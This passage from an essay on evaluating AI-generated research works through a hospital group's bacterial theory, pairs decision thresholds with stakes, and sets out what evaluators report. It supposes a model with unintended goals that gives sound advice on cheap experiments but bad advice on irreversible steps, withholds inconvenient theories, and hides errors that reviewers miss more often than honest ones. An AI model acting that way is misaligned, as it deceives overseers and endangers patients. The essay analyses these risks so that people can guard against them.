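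Carlsmith's proposal would turn some questions of opinion into questions of fact, and Anthropic's results make its first step more credible than it was when he wrote in 2025. But all these experiments assume that what works on tasks with known answers also works on tasks without them. More favourable experiments would not remove that assumption, so the ceiling of 1/*q* applies to them too. Carlsmith says the case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate judgement of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that, without major conceptual advances, people can do this for the first AI systems that match top human safety researchers. If he is right, those systems could help with later assessments, but people would first have to judge whether to trust them.

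### How much evidence each use needs

Evaluators don't have to be equally sure of a result for every purpose. As a simple rule, it makes sense to act on a claim when the odds that it is true exceed the loss if it is false divided by the gain if it is true. The hospital group might apply the rule to its bacterial theory like this:

| Use of the theory | Loss if false ÷ gain if true | Chance needed |
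|---|---|---|
| Test it on immune cells | 1/50 | 2% |
| Publish it as a supported claim | 3 | 75% |
| Let other hospitals and drug companies build on it | 19 | 95% |
| Permanently remove the bacterium from patients | 999 | 99.9% |

The ratios are invented, and the group would have to settle its own before the evidence arrives.

Suppose the theory starts with a 5% chance of being true, and a pass from good evaluators raises that to 32%. That is high enough to justify an experiment on immune cells, even though the theory is probably false. The model's goal matters little at this stage if the group's own staff choose and run a safe experiment. If they let the model design the experiment and operate the robots, they would need evidence about its goal much earlier.

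Suppose the theory then correctly predicts flares from the stored blood samples and survives the cell experiment, and these results together multiply its odds by 10. The theory now has about an 83% chance of being true, which is enough for the group to publish. The group's paper should describe the theory as unproven, make the disclosures promised at the start, and include the data and code.

If an outside laboratory repeats the work and its result multiplies the odds by another 10, the chance rises to 98%, and other groups could reasonably build on the theory. But if both laboratories used the same faulty test for the bacterium, the second result would add very little, and the chance would stay near 83%, which is too low for other groups to build on. Before relying on the theory, drug companies should ask how the second laboratory's methods differed from the first's. They should also record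 which projects depend on the theory, so that a later correction reaches all of them.

Permanently removing the bacterium requires more confidence because patients might need it for something nobody has studied, and they could not get it back. To go from 98% to 99.9%, the group needs evidence that multiplies the odds by a further factor of about 21. A randomised three-year trial could provide this if the chance that the trial is misleading is less than about 5%. The trial should use a reversible treatment, such as a drug that suppresses the bacterium only while patients take it. If that drug prevents the flares, permanent removal offers little extra benefit, and the case for it needs to be stronger still.

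The model's goal matters most here, because a system with a goal its operators didn't intend could give excellent advice on cheap experiments and bad advice on the one step that can't be undone. If the model selected the patients, ran the analysis and wrote the safety report, the case for removal would be only as good as the evidence that the model is honest. The group can avoid this by having people and unrelated software run the trial, so that the evidence for treating patients doesn't depend on the model's goal.

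High stakes also lower the bar for taking a warning seriously. If the group needs to be 99.9% sure, an unresolved objection with a 1% chance of being right is enough to stop it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument about AI risk and compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost. A critic could reply that such probabilities are mostly guesses, and that a sufficiently terrible story could rule out almost any action. The paper answers that decision-makers always have to work with rough probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This second point doesn't apply to every warning, so the group should still ask how the feared harm would come about and what evidence supports it.

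### What to report when only one question is settled

An evaluator may know that a result is correct but not what goal the system was pursuing. The clearest example is a proof that passes every check in Lean. The evaluator should then state exactly which claim the check covers and that readers can rely on that claim without trusting the system. The evaluator should also report who chose the question, how many results the system produced, and whether anyone looked for alternatives that the system left out. Otherwise the hospital group might never learn that its model had withheld an equally true theory that suited the model's own goal less well.

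The evaluator should list the system's unchecked claims separately, including its suggestions for what to do next. A long record of correct proofs is good evidence of mathematical ability, but it gives little reason to trust the system's advice on which safety tests to skip.

Sometimes the evaluator has good evidence that the system is trying to do what its operators want, but can't tell whether its answer is right. The answer deserves about as much weight as an honest specialist's opinion. The report should give the system's accuracy on similar questions that people have since settled, its stated doubts, and the least expensive test that could prove the answer wrong. It should also name the main assumption behind the evidence about the system's goal. For example, a hospital group with no record of its model's accuracy on theories of disease should say so, and not substitute the model's accuracy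 at counting patients.

Evidence about the goal also affects how far a check of the result can be trusted. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager whose code review catches innocent mistakes but not bugs an employee has hidden on purpose. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of honest errors and 70% of hidden ones. They will pass 13% of wrong results if 5% of those results contain hidden errors, and 40% if half of them do. An evaluator who can't rule out a hidden goal should therefore report both miss rates, or at least say that the measured rate applies only to honest errors.

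A valid proof remains valid when the developer updates the model, but evidence about the system's goal, like a measured false-pass rate, applies only to the version that evaluators tested. So the report should name that version.
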